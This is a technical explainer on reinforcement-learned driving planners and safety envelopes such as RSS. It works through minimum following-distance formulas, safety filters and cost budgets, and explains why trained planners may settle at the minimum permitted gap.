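# Learned driving planners and the minimum margins a safety envelope allows

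## What a driving safety envelope permits

The planner is the software that decides, many times a second, how fast an automated vehicle drives, how closely it follows the car ahead and when it changes lanes. Engineers can write a planner as a set of rules, or they can train one, which is then called a learned planner. In reinforcement learning, one way of training a planner, the software drives many simulated journeys, receives a numerical reward for things like progress and comfort, and adjusts itself to increase that reward.

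Developers cannot guarantee that a trained network is safe by inspecting it, so they often add a safety envelope, a fixed rule that limits the vehicle's distances and manoeuvres at given speeds, whatever the planner outputs. A well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model that Mobileye published in 2017. RSS computes a minimum distance between two cars from their speeds, a response time and assumptions about braking.

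A safety envelope sets a minimum gap and permits any gap at or above it. If a planner earns more reward for a shorter gap, because the car arrives sooner or loses fewer places to other drivers, training favors driving at the minimum. Whether learned planners actually do this has to be tested, which requires knowing how the minimum is determined, what enforces it, and how to measure a car's distance from it.

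### Why the planner and the envelope are separate

Mobileye's researchers argued for the separation a year before they published RSS. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) starts from the fact that reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, the average over many drives. Suppose a drive ending in a crash receives a reward of −r, any other drive receives between −1 and 1, and crashes have probability p. Crashes then contribute only −pr to the average. If p is far below 1/r, that term is negligible compared with the rest, and training may favour a reckless policy that completes more overtakes over a defensive one that sometimes gives up.

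Some invented figures show how large the penalty has to be. Suppose a completed overtake earns 1 and an abandoned one −1. A cautious policy that completes 90% of its overtakes averages 0.8. A pushier policy completes 95% and would average 0.9 if it never crashed, but it crashes once in a million attempts. Its average is still higher unless the crash penalty r exceeds 100,000. Raising r further puts the cautious policy ahead but also makes the reward noisier, since the variance grows roughly as pr², where p is the probability of a crash. At r = 200,000 the cautious policy leads by 0.1, but the pushier policy's reward has a standard deviation of about 200, so the learner needs several million attempts to detect the difference. For the accident probability the authors had in mind, one in a billion, the penalty must be far above a billion, and the learner would drive a billion sequences on average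 before its first accident.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learning, and they split the driving policy into two parts. The learned part maps the traffic scene to what they called Desires: a target speed, a lateral position, and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to it, take the way from it, or keep an offset). An unlearned trajectory planner converts the Desires into penalties and looks for the short trajectory with the lowest total penalty that satisfies the hard constraints. In their test case, a double merge where traffic from both sides has to cross over, "give way" meant a penalty for reaching the crossing point less than half a second after the other car. The planner could break that half-second margin and take the penalty, but the hard constraints forbade leaving the roadway or coming close to another car's predicted position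 at nearly the same moment. They ran the merge in simulation and called it a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. They reported no gaps, so the demonstration is evidence that the architecture can work, but it doesn't show what gaps such a planner settles on.

Current products use the same division. Mobileye describes a fast layer that includes the safety checks and a slower one for decisions that do not affect safety. It develops its driving policy by self-play, in which simulated road users learn by driving among one another. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the method as multi-agent reinforcement learning. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end AI system for the core driving alongside a classical safety system. PlusAI (2026) also trains its truck planner by self-play, and a layer named Guardrails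 screens the candidate trajectories for collisions before the truck commits to one. These are the companies' own accounts of their architecture, and they do not establish how close to the limit any of these vehicles drives.

### The minimum following distance

RSS gave the hard constraints an explicit form. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, considered a rear car at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at speed $v_f$ and asked how much room the rear car needs in the worst case they considered reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate $b_f$, the hardest braking that the model assumes of it. The rear car does not react for a response time ρ, and may even be accelerating at a rate $a$ during it. Only then does it brake, at a rate of at least $b_r$, until it stops. The smallest safe gap, bumper to bumper, is

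$$d_{\min} = \max\Big(0,\; v_r\rho + a\rho^2/2 + u^2/(2b_r) - v_f^2/(2b_f)\Big), \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

where $u$ is the rear car's speed at the end of the response time, and a negative result counts as zero. The opening term is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it reacts, and the next one adds what it gains by accelerating meanwhile. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has by then reached. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, since the front car also travels some way before it stops.

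The table gives the formula's result for two values of the follower's assumed braking. Both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, acceleration during the response is 2 m/s², and the leader brakes at 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at 30 m/s during the response | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
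| Follower's braking distance from 31 m/s | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Less the leader's braking distance | −56.25 m | −56.25 m |
| Minimum gap | about 79 m | about 39 m |
| The same as a time headway | 2.64 s | 1.30 s |

Time headway here is the gap divided by the follower's speed. The minimum differs by a factor of two between 4 and 6 m/s², although the cars and their speeds are the same in both columns. Mobileye compares its rule with the two-second rule that human drivers learn, which gives a gap of 60 m at this speed. That gap is below the minimum in one column of the table and well above it in the other.

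The required gap depends mostly on the assumed values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged in their RSS paper. Assuming a very large value for the leader's braking makes the model sounder, because fewer real cars will brake harder than assumed, but it makes the driving extremely defensive. If the assumed braking were unlimited, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in the 4 m/s² example would require a gap of 135 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these parameters. They also noted that highway drivers often keep a gap of much less than 1.5 seconds, so a strict setting makes an automated car keep a much longer gap than the traffic around it.

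Some later designs vary the parameters with conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to adapt the envelope to the scene, caps the follower's assumed braking at the friction coefficient times gravity, the most the road surface can support. At that limit, 4 m/s² corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.41 and 6 m/s² to about 0.61, so the two columns could describe one car on two surfaces if the assumption about the leader stays the same. The same formula adds a visibility margin that grows with speed and falls to zero when the view ahead is perfect.

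A car driving at exactly $d_{\min}$ has no spare margin within the model. If the worst case then occurs, the two cars come to rest just touching, and any shorter gap would end in a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes this with a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the longitudinal rule is both safe and optimal. Any remaining margin comes from the model's assumptions. *ScenePilot* (2026) traces the conservatism of RSS distances mainly to the response window and the weak braking that the formula assigns to the follower. The gap is therefore longer than necessary for a car that reacts faster or brakes harder than assumed, and too short for one that does worse.

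The formula also assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. If the follower brakes harder, the cars can be closest when their speeds match, while both are still moving. Avoiding a collision at that moment can require a larger following distance than avoiding one at standstill. *ScenePilot* therefore computes both distances and uses the larger one.

### Lateral distance and cutting in

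Cars in neighbouring lanes need a sideways minimum too. RSS assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake laterally until neither is moving sideways, and it requires a small buffer μ between them at the end. Let $w_i$ be the speed at which car $i$ is moving towards the other at the start, and $w_i'$ its speed towards the other at the end of the response time. If it then brakes sideways at a rate $b_{\text{lat}}$, it moves a distance $s_i$ towards the other car in all, and the minimum is the buffer plus the two distances:

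$$s_i = \rho\,(w_i + w_i')/2 + (w_i')^2/(2b_{\text{lat}}), \qquad d_{\text{lat}} = \mu + \max(0,\; s_1 + s_2)$$

*PALCAS* (2026), a lane-change advisory system, uses a buffer of 0.1 m and lateral braking of 1 m/s². If we also assume a response time of 0.5 s and a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², two cars holding their lanes need 0.6 m between them. If the left car is drifting towards the right one at 1 m/s, they need 2.1 m.

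*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) restates the definition that a situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. The definition requires both because cars side by side are always too close longitudinally and cars in single file are always too close laterally. Who must act depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car moves toward the next lane while too close longitudinally to a car there, the lateral distance becomes unsafe last, and the car moving over must stop its sideways movement. If the longitudinal distance was safe when it moved over but later becomes too short, the car behind must brake.

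RSS turns "do not cut in recklessly" into numbers by requiring a car that cuts in to leave at least $d_{\min}$ to the car behind, with that car as the follower in the formula, and at least $d_{\min}$ to its new leader. With all three cars at 30 m/s, the opening has to be about 158 m plus the length of the car at the 4 m/s² setting, or about 78 m plus that length at 6 m/s². A car that enters at 25 m/s in front of one doing 30 m/s needs a larger gap behind it, 96 m at the 4 m/s² setting.

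*eRSS-RAMP* (Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2024) specifies when these gaps must exist during a motorway merge. It assumes that the car behind accelerates as hard as it can during the first half of the lane change, and it requires the full RSS distance between that car and the merging car at the halfway point. The RSS distance to the car ahead is required at the end of the manoeuvre. If no such space appears, the merging car stops before its lane runs out.

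These rules let a careful car sometimes make other drivers adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reasoned that a car that never did so would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as imposing an obligation to avoid aggressive driving while giving permission to drive assertively. A planner that takes a gap of exactly the minimum length uses that permission in full.

### What the car must do when a distance becomes unsafe

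RSS regulates how cars respond when a gap falls below the minimum. The short gap itself is not a fault, since leaders slow down and other drivers squeeze in. Once the situation becomes dangerous, the rear car may do anything during the response time except accelerate by more than the assumed $a$. It must then brake by at least $b_r$ until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must never brake harder than $b_f$. In a lateral conflict, each car must stop moving towards the other. If one driver fails to respond, the other must take evasive action where it can do so without causing a different accident.

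A car that starts from a safe gap and responds properly each time the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. The proof is by induction from one safe moment to the next.

A planner that keeps only the minimum gap is always close to triggering the response. In the 79 m example, if the leader eases off from 30 to 29 m/s before the gap has changed, the minimum rises to about 83 m. The follower is now almost 4 m short, and unless the gap recovers within half a second, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the constraints are for extreme cases and that ideally a car would never need them. Their goals for the planner include following a car "at a distance of 2 seconds", but that target is part of the driving policy, and the safety rule does not make a trained planner adopt such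 a target.

### Three ways to impose an envelope

A safety filter, or shield, checks each action the planner proposes before the car carries it out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, such as a fixed emergency manoeuvre, and projecting it, which selects the safe action closest to the proposal. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set, so actions cluster there. A recording of a filtered car may therefore show it driving at the limit because of the filter, not the planner.

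A mask removes unsafe options before the planner chooses, so it suits planners that pick from a short list such as "keep lane" or "change left". *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-change system of this type, which falls back on adaptive cruise control when no safe option remains. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), a safe-distance rule determines which actions are allowed. A masked planner never proposes a forbidden action, so its violation count will be zero whether it tends to leave long gaps or short ones.

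A cost budget works during training. The developer gives each breach a cost and asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

This is constrained reinforcement learning. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that tested shields in the CARLA driving simulator, distinguishes this method, which optimises the policy under constraints, from shielding, which blocks dangerous actions as they arise. The budget d limits an average, so a policy can breach the minimum distance on some drives and stay within budget overall. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class the method among soft constraints, without a hard guarantee. For such a planner, "driving at the limit" means using the whole budget, which need not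 mean keeping a steady gap of $d_{\min}$.

Many studies take a weaker approach than any of these and subtract a penalty from the reward when the car gets too close. *PALCAS* uses the RSS distances in this way. The planner can then accept a short gap in exchange for other rewards. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) trained ten policies with each of three safety rewards. Without a filter, every policy collided on a map it had not seen, and the paper gives this as the reason to add a filter at run time.

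Developers can also combine a penalty with a filter. In tests on a pendulum and a quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that training improved when the learner lost reward each time the safety check stepped in. Such a penalty would plausibly also teach a driving planner to keep some distance from the limit, since relying on the filter would reduce its reward.

### Slack and how to measure it

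Slack is the actual gap minus the minimum permitted gap:

$$\text{slack}(t) = d(t) - d_{\min}\big(v_r(t), v_f(t)\big)$$

At zero slack, the car drives exactly at the envelope's limit. A car that follows two seconds behind its leader at 30 m/s has 21 m of slack if the envelope assumes follower braking of 6 m/s², but is 19 m short if it assumes 4 m/s². A gap in metres or a headway in seconds is therefore hard to interpret without the speeds and the envelope's parameters. Time-to-collision, another common measure, is worse for this purpose because it divides the gap by the closing speed, so it is infinite for two cars at equal speed whether they are 5 m or 500 m apart.

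To show that a planner settles at the limit, a study has to report how slack is distributed over time, not just the smallest slack on a drive. Suppose two planners each drive for an hour behind other cars, commit no violations and record a smallest slack of half a metre. The first spends fifty minutes with between zero and 2 m of slack. The second keeps about 40 m and comes close to the limit once, when a van pulls in ahead. Only the first settles at the limit, but a study that reported only minimum slack and violation counts would show no difference between them.

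The distribution should cover only the time when a vehicle ahead is holding the car back, since slack on an empty road is large however the planner drives. It should leave out vehicles at a safe lateral distance, for which a short longitudinal gap is not a hazard. Shortfalls caused by another driver cutting in belong in a separate count. If a filter is active, the study should also report how often it intervened and what the planner had proposed each time, so that readers can distinguish the planner's behavior from the filter's.

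Even a narrow peak near zero doesn't prove that the envelope sets the following distance, because the reward alone might favor the same gap. A developer can test this by changing the limit and retraining the planner. Suppose a planner follows at 79 m under the 4 m/s² envelope, and the developer retrains it with the assumption changed to 6 m/s². If the planner closes to 39 m, the envelope was setting the distance, but if it stays at 79 m, the reward was setting it.

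## Theory: when the best policy lies on the constraint

The envelope's minimum affects a planner's following distance only if the planner would otherwise get the most reward from a shorter gap. In that case, the planner may do best by keeping exactly the minimum gap. In optimisation theory, a constraint is active when it holds with equality at the best permitted choice, so that loosening it would raise the reward.

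### A toy reward for following distance

Suppose a planner's only choice is its time headway $h$, in seconds, and its reward is

$$R(h) = -h - 4/h$$

The numbers are invented. The term $-h$ penalizes long gaps, as a reward for using road space efficiently would, and $-4/h$ penalizes very short ones. The slope of the reward, $-1 + 4/h^2$, is zero at $h = 2$, so with no envelope the planner does best at 2 s, where the reward is −4.

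The earlier example gave two RSS minimums at 30 m/s, 2.64 s and 1.30 s. The 2.64 s minimum rules out the reward peak at 2 s. The reward falls steadily beyond 2 s, so the best permitted headway is exactly 2.64 s, with a reward of −4.16 and no slack. Under the 1.30 s minimum, the planner stays at 2 s with 0.7 s (21 m) of slack, and removing the envelope would not change its headway.

The multiplier, written $\lambda$, measures how much reward the constraint costs at the margin. For a minimum headway $m$, the best choice satisfies

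$$R'(h) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(h - m) = 0$$

The last equation requires either the slack or the multiplier to be zero. At 2.64 s the slope of the reward is about −0.43, so $\lambda$ is about 0.43, and lowering the minimum by 0.1 s would raise the reward by roughly 0.04. At 2 s the slope and the multiplier are both zero.

Replacing the 4 in the reward with another positive number $k$ moves the peak to $\sqrt{k}$, and the planner settles at the larger of $m$ and $\sqrt{k}$. If a developer lowers the minimum from 2.64 s to 1.30 s and retrains with $k = 1$, the peak is at 1 s and the planner follows both the old and new minimums exactly. With $k = 4$, the same change shrinks the gap from 79 m to 60 m, still well above the new limit of 39 m. A change in the gap after retraining therefore shows that the old limit was active, but not that the new one is.

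The toy reward has a single peak, but real rewards may have more than one. Suppose the highest peak lies below the minimum headway and a lower peak lies above it, perhaps because a long headway lets the car coast through stop-and-go traffic without braking. The best permitted headway may then be at the lower peak rather than at the minimum, even though the envelope forbids the best headway overall.

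### The boundary optimality theorem

If the highest-reward policy for a planner trained under a cost budget would exceed that budget, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for problems with finitely many situations and actions. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and $d$ the budget. Both totals are discounted so that later steps count for less. The policies include every rule that assigns fixed probabilities to the actions in each situation.

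The theorem applies when at least one policy stays within the budget and every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds it. Under these conditions, every policy with the highest reward among those within the budget has $J_c(\pi) = d$.

The proof works by blending policies. Fan and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some other policy. Suppose a best permitted policy $\pi^*$ left part of the budget unspent. Take a policy $\pi_r$ that maximises reward regardless of cost. It must earn strictly more than $\pi^*$, since otherwise $\pi^*$ would itself be an unconstrained maximiser within the budget, which the conditions exclude. Blending in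 a share $q$ of $\pi_r$ therefore raises the reward, and the blend stays within the budget as long as

$$q \le \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_r) - J_c(\pi^*)}$$

The right-hand side is positive because $\pi^*$ left budget unspent. A better permitted policy therefore exists, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ was best.

In an invented example, a cautious policy has a reward of 50 and a cost of 6, a pushy one has a reward of 80 and a cost of 26, and the cost limit is 10. The formula allows a blend with a 20% share of the pushy policy, and this blend has a reward of 56 and a cost of exactly 10.

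Blending also explains why a reward with two peaks is no exception. The policy can spend some of its time at a short gap and the rest at a long one, instead of choosing one following distance. A neural network may not represent every such blend. Fan and colleagues extend the result only to networks that can match the best policy under the budget, and warn that the best setting of a more limited network might not use the whole budget.

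### Why a spent budget does not mean a minimum gap

The budget limits the average cost over time and over drives. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (a 2026 highway lane-change study) assigns a cost when the time headway to a surrounding vehicle, ahead or behind, falls below a threshold. Under a cost like this, driving exactly at the threshold uses none of the budget. A planner can use the budget only by driving below the threshold part of the time, and the theorem doesn't restrict how it drives the rest of the time.

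Suppose each drive lasts 1,000 seconds, each second below the threshold costs 1, and the budget is 10, ignoring discounting. One planner might follow at a generous 3 s headway and dip below the threshold for ten seconds while merging. Another might stay just above the threshold for all but ten seconds. A planner that breached for 100 seconds on one drive in ten, and on no others, would also use exactly the budget on average. Discounting further loosens the link between the budget and the headways a planner keeps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a breach 100 steps into the drive counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

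In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to cost budgets mainly because they allow rare, severe breaches, since an acceptable average can include a catastrophic drive. Setting the budget to zero rules out breaches, but the boundary theorem then gives no information about slack under a hard minimum such as the RSS distance. If costs are never negative, every policy that avoids breaches has a total cost of zero, which equals the budget. A planner that stays 200 m behind its leader therefore meets the condition $J_c = d$ just as exactly as one that follows at 79 m.

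A developer could instead define a cost that grows continuously as the gap shrinks. Using the whole budget would then fix the average closeness of the vehicles, but the gap could still vary widely.

### Why training can stop short of the limit

The theorem locates the best policy, and training may not reach it. Fan and colleagues also calculate what a policy could gain by using some of its unspent budget. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, meaning the directions in which small changes to the network's parameters raise each of them fastest. If the policy has an amount $b$ of budget left and takes a step along $g_c$ that spends a fraction $\beta$ of it, the reward changes by about

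$$\Delta J_r \approx \beta\, b\, \frac{\langle g_r, g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}$$

The ratio on the right is the reward gained per unit of extra cost, a local counterpart of the multiplier. With 4 units of budget left and a ratio of 1.5, using half of what is left raises the reward by about 3. The approximation holds when both gradients change smoothly and the unused budget is small. If the ratio is negative, moving towards the limit lowers the reward, so a planner with unused budget isn't necessarily giving up any reward.

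Even when the ratio is positive, standard gradient methods often settle inside the limit, as Fan and colleagues remark. Many of these methods learn a penalty weight for cost, raising it after the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it after the policy stays below. The weight can't fall below zero, and once it reaches zero, staying below the limit no longer affects training. Other methods correct only policies that exceed the limit, so they treat a policy far below it the same as one exactly at it.

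Fan and colleagues therefore add a term to the update that pushes the policy's cost up when it is below the budget and down when it is above. In the one simulated navigation task they tested, their method earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the two methods they compared it with stayed well below it. The task involved no road traffic, but the result shows that the training algorithm can affect how much of the budget a policy uses, even when the reward and budget are the same.

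The added push does not depend on whether the constraint is active. In the toy problem, if closeness is the cost and the budget corresponds to a 1.30 s minimum, the update would push the headway from 2 s down to 1.30 s, even though this lowers the reward from −4 to −4.38. A planner trained this way could drive at the limit even though its reward favours a longer gap.

### Learning behind a perfect safety filter

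A filter enforces a hard minimum margin at every step. Oh and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, learning with such a filter in place does not sacrifice performance. They start from a set of failure states, such as collisions, that the vehicle must never enter. The safe set contains every situation from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For a following car, it excludes gaps so short that braking could no longer prevent a crash. An action is safe if every situation it might lead to is in the safe set.

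A perfect filter always outputs a safe action, and it leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and stays the same over time, and that training starts inside the safe set. It also assumes bounded rewards and an environment whose behaviour does not change, along with some technical conditions on the spaces involved. Three results follow:

- The vehicle never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm the developer uses.
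- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges behind the filter, provided its usual conditions on step sizes and exploration still hold.
- A policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal behind the filter is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails, provided it runs through the same filter.

The proof of the last result compares two Bellman equations. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the best achievable sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Behind the filter, the planner can propose any action $a$ in situation $s$, but the vehicle carries out the filtered action $\phi(s,a)$. Since the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions,

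$$\sup_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\} = \sup_{a\ \text{safe}}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V$ is the value function and $s'$ is the situation that follows the executed action. Each equation has only one solution, so the best values with and without the filter's involvement agree.

The result concerns reward, and it applies whether or not the best safe policy keeps slack. In the toy problem, optimal learning gives 2.64 s behind a 2.64 s filter and 2 s behind a 1.30 s filter. Some current planners also fall outside the result's assumptions. Mobileye and PlusAI train theirs by self-play, and if the surrounding road users are learning too, the environment changes during training and the convergence result does not directly apply.

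The theorem also doesn't determine what the planner proposes. A planner that keeps proposing an unsafe action can receive as much reward as one that proposes the filter's replacement from the start. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026). With the projection filters they studied, many unsafe proposals have the same nearest safe action and so lead to the same reward, which gives the learner no signal about how far beyond the limit it has gone.

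In their illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the best action was safe, but the learned policy never proposed a safe action, and the filtered actions still missed the best one. The same problem could keep a car with a safety filter at its minimum distance even when a longer gap would earn more reward. A filtered car driving at the minimum distance is therefore only weak evidence that the best policy lies on the constraint.

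A penalty for each intervention restores the missing signal. Markgraf and colleagues found that putting this penalty in the reward can move the policy into the interior of the safe set, because the learner then accounts for future interventions as well. They also found that penalizing only the size of the current correction can bring the proposals no further than the boundary.

They compared similar versions of the two penalties with the filter built into a deterministic policy. The version that accounts for future interventions did better on a pendulum, the quadrotor and an energy-management task. The version that stops at the boundary had an advantage in a navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. This pattern fits the theory, since extra clearance should reduce performance more where the best safe route runs near the limit.

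### What the most permissive filter does to slack

Oh and colleagues advise developers to train and deploy with the most permissive filter available, because a stricter filter forbids some safe actions that the best policy may need. The advice is sound for reward, but following it can shorten the following distance. Loosening a limit can raise the best achievable reward only if the new best policy does something the old limit ruled out. In the toy problem, moving from the 2.64 s filter to the 1.30 s filter raises the reward by 0.16, entirely because the policy can close the gap to 2 s. Loosening the filter beyond 1.30 s does not raise the reward any further.

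With a reward that peaks at 1 s, the car's actual distance would fall with each new minimum, from 79 m to 39 m and eventually to 30 m. Slack would remain zero until the minimum fell below 1 s, so a developer who monitored only slack would not notice that the distance had shrunk by more than half.

The filter is also perfect only relative to a model of the environment. The theorem requires it to protect against every outcome with positive probability, while RSS protects only against its assumed worst case. Where that assumption is cautious, a car at the RSS minimum still has some physical margin. A more permissive filter allows the planner to use that margin, and a planner whose reward peaks at a short gap will use it up.

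The experiments in the same work used a small wheeled robot in a simulated arena with fixed walls and, in one task, pillars. The safety rule required a clearance of only 2 cm. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, to check that the robot could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded the unfiltered baselines. The rewards and violations that Oh and colleagues reported don't show how close to the 2 cm limit the robot usually travelled.

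### Which driving rewards favour short gaps

A reward for speed gives a planner almost no reason to follow a steady leader closely. If the car ahead holds 30 m/s, the follower averages 30 m/s at a gap of either 39 m or 79 m. Closing the gap from 79 m to 39 m gains 40 m once, which shortens the trip by 1.3 seconds. That is 0.04% of the distance covered in an hour, though it is 2.7% of the distance covered in a 50-second training episode. A lasting preference for a short gap has to come from something else in the reward or the traffic.

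Many developers directly reward the planner for keeping a particular gap. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists time-headway rewards that discourage tailgating and rewards for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) penalises the squared difference between the car's speed and a desired speed calculated from the gap. In steady following below the free-flow speed, this penalty is zero when the gap equals a standstill distance plus the product of the car's speed and the desired time gap. If that gap is longer than the envelope's minimum, the penalty gives the planner no incentive to approach the minimum.

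In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) took their preferred headway from human drivers. They fitted a log-normal curve to 1,341 recorded car-following events and used its height as a reward. With their parameters, $\mu = 0.4226$ and $\sigma = 0.4365$, the curve peaks at $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$, or about 1.26 s. Their headway includes the length of the car ahead, so at 30 m/s behind a 5 m car, the peak corresponds to a gap of about 33 m, which is shorter than both RSS minimums, 39 m and 79 m.

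They trained on a simulated urban road, where speeds are lower. At 50 km/h, the headway term peaks at a gap of 12.5 m, which is below both RSS minimums of about 14 m and 23 m. Their system did not use an RSS envelope, but if a developer added one with either setting, the headway term would make the envelope active at both speeds. The "fast" reward gives this term twice the weight it has in "comfort" mode, which in steady following doubles the multiplier but does not move the peak.

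The shape of the reward curve also affects the gap a planner keeps. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses a log-normal reward for distance because it drops more steeply below the desired gap than above it. A planner that cannot hold the desired gap exactly would then earn more reward by erring on the long side.

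Shorter gaps let more cars use a lane. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,290 cars an hour with 79 m gaps and about 2,450 with 39 m gaps. A planner rewarded for the flow of the whole lane therefore has a lasting incentive to shorten its gap.

Saving fuel can favour a gap longer than the minimum, because the extra room lets a car absorb its leader's braking without braking as hard. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded low energy use and gentle acceleration, and had to add terms to stop the gap from growing too large. Their reward falls by 0.005 for each second of time gap and by 0.6 whenever the gap leaves a permitted range. They also made the car accelerate whenever the gap exceeded both 120 m and six seconds of travel. The lower end of the permitted range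 was 30 m when both cars were travelling at 30 m/s. The time-gap penalty favours that minimum and the energy term favours a longer gap, so the weights determine whether the minimum is active.

**Overtaking and changing lanes.** A speed reward has much more effect when another lane is moving faster. A car stuck at 25 m/s beside a lane moving at 30 m/s falls 300 m behind that lane every minute, far more than the 40 m it could gain by moving closer to the car ahead. Taking the shortest permitted opening lets it stop losing ground sooner. The lane-change study that penalized short headways also gives the car more reward at each step the closer it is to its target lane, so waiting for a larger opening reduces its reward. These incentives affect the gaps a planner accepts when changing lanes, and the same planner might still keep a long distance while following.

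*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 of them used reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that the designers expect to lead to good driving. One of these rewarded passing other vehicles, while another rewarded increasing the distance from them.

A shorter gap can keep other cars from cutting in. Each time a car cuts in, the follower has to drop back to restore its gap. At 30 m/s with a 79 m minimum gap, a 5 m car that joins the lane and stays there puts the follower 84 m, or 2.8 seconds, further back. If a shorter gap prevents enough of these delays, it will earn more reward even when the reward is for speed alone.

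Truck data support part of this argument. *Analysis of Car Cut-ins Between Trucks Based on Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* (2022) examined about 18,500 cut-ins and found that they became more likely when the truck followed at more than 23.5 m. After a cut-in, the truck often had to brake and fall back a further 15.5 m from its original leader. Both RSS minimums at 30 m/s are well above 23.5 m, so an automated vehicle would still be exposed to cut-ins even if it followed at exactly the minimum distance. If cut-ins keep becoming more likely as the gap grows, the planner would do best to leave as little room beyond the minimum as possible.

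Automated cars may be under more of this pressure than other vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that, in recordings from Waymo's vehicles, drivers cut in ahead of the automated car with a median gap of 7.58 m, compared with 9.57 m ahead of human-driven cars. The study counted only cut-ins within 25 m and did not test whether a shorter following distance would have prevented any of them.

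A planner can learn to defend its gap only if the simulated traffic cuts in during training. Lichtlé and colleagues trained their planner in a single lane and added lane changes only for evaluation, so it could not learn to do this.

### When the gap cannot be held exactly

So far we have assumed that the planner can hold any headway it chooses. On the road, both the gap and the minimum keep changing, so a planner that aims exactly for the minimum will often fall below it. The best target then depends on the penalty for those breaches.

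The toy reward can include this through a penalty for the share of time the planner spends below the minimum. If the headway varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1 s, or 3 m at 30 m/s, the best target is as follows.

| Minimum | Variation in headway | Penalty for time below the minimum | Best target | Slack at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 s | none | breaches impossible | 2.00 s | 0.70 s |
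| 2.64 s | none | breaches impossible | 2.64 s | 0 |
| 2.64 s | 0.1 s | 10 | 2.93 s | 0.29 s |
| 2.64 s | 0.1 s | 1 | 2.84 s | 0.20 s |
| 2.64 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 | 2.00 s | −0.64 s |

With a penalty of 0.1, the planner's best policy is to stay below the minimum gap and incur the penalty all the time. A penalty of 1 is enough to keep it about 6 m above the minimum, and raising the penalty to 10 adds less than 3 m to that buffer. The buffer depends much more on how accurately the planner can control its gap, so a planner that gets better at following should also move closer to the minimum.

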